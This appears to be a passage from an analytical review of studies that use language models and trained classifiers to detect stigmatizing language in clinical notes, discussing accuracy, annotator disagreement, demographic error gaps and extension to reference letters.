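Few organisations have the thousands of labelled notes that training requires. In a 2025 comparison on 5,043 sentences from Boston discharge summaries, Llama 3 reached an F1 of 0.901 with 32 labelled examples in the prompt. RoBERTa, trained on 3,543 sentences, reached 0.931, with 95% precision and 91% recall. The best prompt included the suspicious word and descriptions of five signs of stigma, such as questioning the patient's credibility.

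All those sentences contained a suspicious term, and 64% were stigmatizing, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 0.78. Five models given only a yes-or-no question averaged 0.746. The good results therefore depend on the definition and examples. The comparison did not include notes from another hospital.

Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, varied the settings systematically. They used 3,643 notes from one teaching hospital, of which 1,783 were stigmatizing according to two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements. They ran two small Llama models at three temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), with and without six labelled examples in the prompt. At the lowest temperature, the results were:

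| Model | Examples | Stigmatizing notes found | Clean notes wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Six | 94.1% | 52.6% | 70.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 15.2% | 1.7% | 57.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | Six | 28.9% | 5.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 2.0% | 0.3% | 51.9% |

Adding examples made both models much more likely to flag notes. The larger model then found nearly every stigmatizing note but also flagged more than half of the others. In this sample, 63% of the notes it flagged were stigmatizing. If only 2.5% of all notes were stigmatizing, that share would fall to about one in 23. Its false alarms included neutral medical descriptions such as "controlled diabetes", a mistake one would hope a language model could avoid.

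Temperature changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in any setup, and some of those differences may be noise because Xavier and colleagues did not repeat the runs. They report higher accuracy on emergency notes (69.4%) than on plans of care (55.8%). Most of that difference comes from the share of stigmatizing notes, which was 33% for emergency notes and 60% for plans of care. In both types, the models left about 85% of clean notes alone but found only 35% to 39% of stigmatizing ones.

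These are small models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the results say little about the best current models.

### GPT-4 on emergency notes

In *Identifying and Characterizing Bias at Scale in Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, Apakama, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search 50,000 emergency notes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, one per patient. They used the same four categories as Singh later did, and adjusted the prompt on 100 sentences before the main run. GPT-4 flagged 3,229 notes, or 6.5%.

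Two emergency clinicians checked 100 flagged notes and 100 unflagged ones. They agreed with 84 of the flags and found 4 missed cases. The study reports 95% sensitivity and 86% specificity, but those figures apply to a sample in which half the notes had flags. If the same rates held across all the notes, about 2,710 flagged notes (84%) would be true cases and about 1,870 unflagged notes (4%) would be missed cases. Sensitivity would then be 2,710/4,580, or about 59%, and specificity about 99%. Because the sample contained only four missed cases, sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 84%.

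The clinicians also seem to have reviewed GPT-4's answers instead of labelling the notes independently, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Stereotyping was the hardest category, with 43% precision and 50% recall, though these figures are consistent with a sample in which only three of seven flags were correct. Apakama and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 500 discharge summaries from Boston, and it flagged 7.4% of them, but their accuracy table covers only the New York notes.

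GPT-4 suggested neutral wording for the passages it flagged. The same two clinicians rated the suggestions an average of 9.6 on a scale from 0 (much worse) to 10 (much improved), with 5 meaning no real change. They did not rate kindness and accuracy separately, and kinder wording can leave out important details. For example, one passage flagged as judgmental stated that a patient had been "snorting and injecting heroin to cope with pain". A rewrite that mentioned only drug use would omit the injecting, which affects the risk of infection.

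High ratings also don't show that the next reader would treat the patient differently. In the nine-model experiment, notes that the models had rewritten in neutral language still led to less care than notes that were neutral from the start. Apakama and colleagues want clinicians to see the alternatives and think about their choice of words, and don't propose replacing the original text. This seems a better use of suggestions that may omit facts.

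### Disagreement about what counts

A detector can only be as good as the labels used to test it. For the CARE-SD tools, two annotators agreed on 87% of sentences. Researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.74 for stigmatizing labels, where 1 is perfect. If two annotators each flag only 2.5% of notes, they would agree on 95% of notes by chance, so even 97% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.38.

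Annotators on one team can also agree with one another but use a different definition from another team. Xavier and colleagues give "The patient declined the procedure" as part of an example of neutral language, but the lexicon used at Irvine includes "declined". Teams also differ on quotation marks. Sethi and colleagues did not count "drunk" as stigmatizing when a note quoted the patient's own description, whereas Xavier and colleagues treat quotation marks as a possible sign of disbelief. Both rules are sensible, but a detector trained under one would appear to make errors when evaluated under the other. "Patient states" is even harder to label because it can express doubt or merely attribute a statement.

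None of these studies reports that patients labelled the notes. Patients' views enter indirectly, through research showing that patients find some of the terms on the published lists stigmatizing. Clinicians and researchers therefore mostly decide whether a sentence demeans someone. Patients may also disagree among themselves. Apakama and colleagues note that older people may find "queer" insulting while younger people use it positively. It would make sense to have patients and clinicians label the same sample and to report where their labels differ.

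### Errors that differ between groups

A small difference in a detector's accuracy between two groups can make their notes appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 2.5% of notes about each group are stigmatizing, and the detector's specificity is 95% for one group and 94% for the other. The share of notes flagged will differ by almost one percentage point, more than the adjusted racial gap of 0.67 points that Himmelstein and colleagues measured. An organisation that uses such a detector to compare summaries with source texts could mistake the detector's errors for bias in the summarizing model.

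The 2025 comparison of prompting and training measured whether error rates differed across demographic groups. The share of stigmatizing sentences that trained classifiers detected differed from the median across groups by up to 10.8 percentage points for an age group and 6.4 for a racial group. The share of clean sentences they wrongly flagged differed by up to 4.3 points for a racial group. With prompted models, these differences were all under 3 points. The trained classifiers probably had larger differences because they learned most about the groups that were common in their training data. The sentences came from one hospital, so the results don't establish that prompting is fairer in general.

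At Mount Sinai, GPT-4 flagged 8.3% of notes about Black patients and 6.0% of notes about White patients. A difference of 2 or 3 percentage points in specificity between the groups could produce this gap, and the published accuracy figures do not compare groups. The gap between homeless patients (27.0%) and housed patients (5.5%) would be much harder to explain this way, although the analysis did not adjust for other differences between them.

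### Wording that a model misses but reacts to

Huang and colleagues attributed the weak results of rewriting to models reacting to stigmatizing language they struggle to identify. This is plausible, though they did not test detection directly. Whether a model flags a phrase depends on its threshold for calling language stigmatizing. The larger Llama model found 15% of stigmatizing notes without examples and 94% with them, though the model itself had not changed. A treatment decision does not need such a threshold, because every phrase in the note can shift it slightly.

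Some stigmatizing phrases also look like ordinary findings. In one of the experiment's pairs, the neutral note says that discomfort limited a movement test, and the stigmatizing one says "poor effort with range of motion testing". The second version suggests the patient wasn't trying, but it contains none of the typical markers of doubt that Huang and colleagues list, such as "claims" and "supposedly".

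A direct test would give a model the same notes twice, once to flag stigmatizing phrases and once to choose a treatment. If replacing an unflagged phrase with a neutral one changed the model's choice, that would show the model was influenced by wording it had failed to flag. Until someone runs this test, an organisation shouldn't assume that a note won't bias a model's choices just because the model flagged nothing in it.

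### Using the detectors on letters and reviews

The methods could be used on reference letters and performance reviews, but the accuracy measured on clinical notes does not apply there. Words like "noncompliant" rarely appear in letters, and a classifier trained on intensive-care notes was given no examples of "needed direction". Even within medicine, *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* warns that research on general medical patients may miss language specific to a discipline. Software borrowed from another setting can also make mistakes, as the automatic sentiment tool did when it misjudged the most "negative" performance reviews.

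Prompting a language model is probably the easiest way to start, because an employer can define doubt, faint praise and vague criticism in the prompt and add examples from its own reviews. To check the model's accuracy, the employer would then need people to label random samples of flagged and unflagged reviews, and would need to weight the results by how common each group is.

The bigger obstacle is that much coded language in letters, such as "hard-working", isn't objectionable in any single letter. A detector that flags bad phrases would also miss a letter that merely lacks strong praise. For letters, it makes more sense for the detector to count each kind of praise and doubt and compare the counts between groups with similar records.
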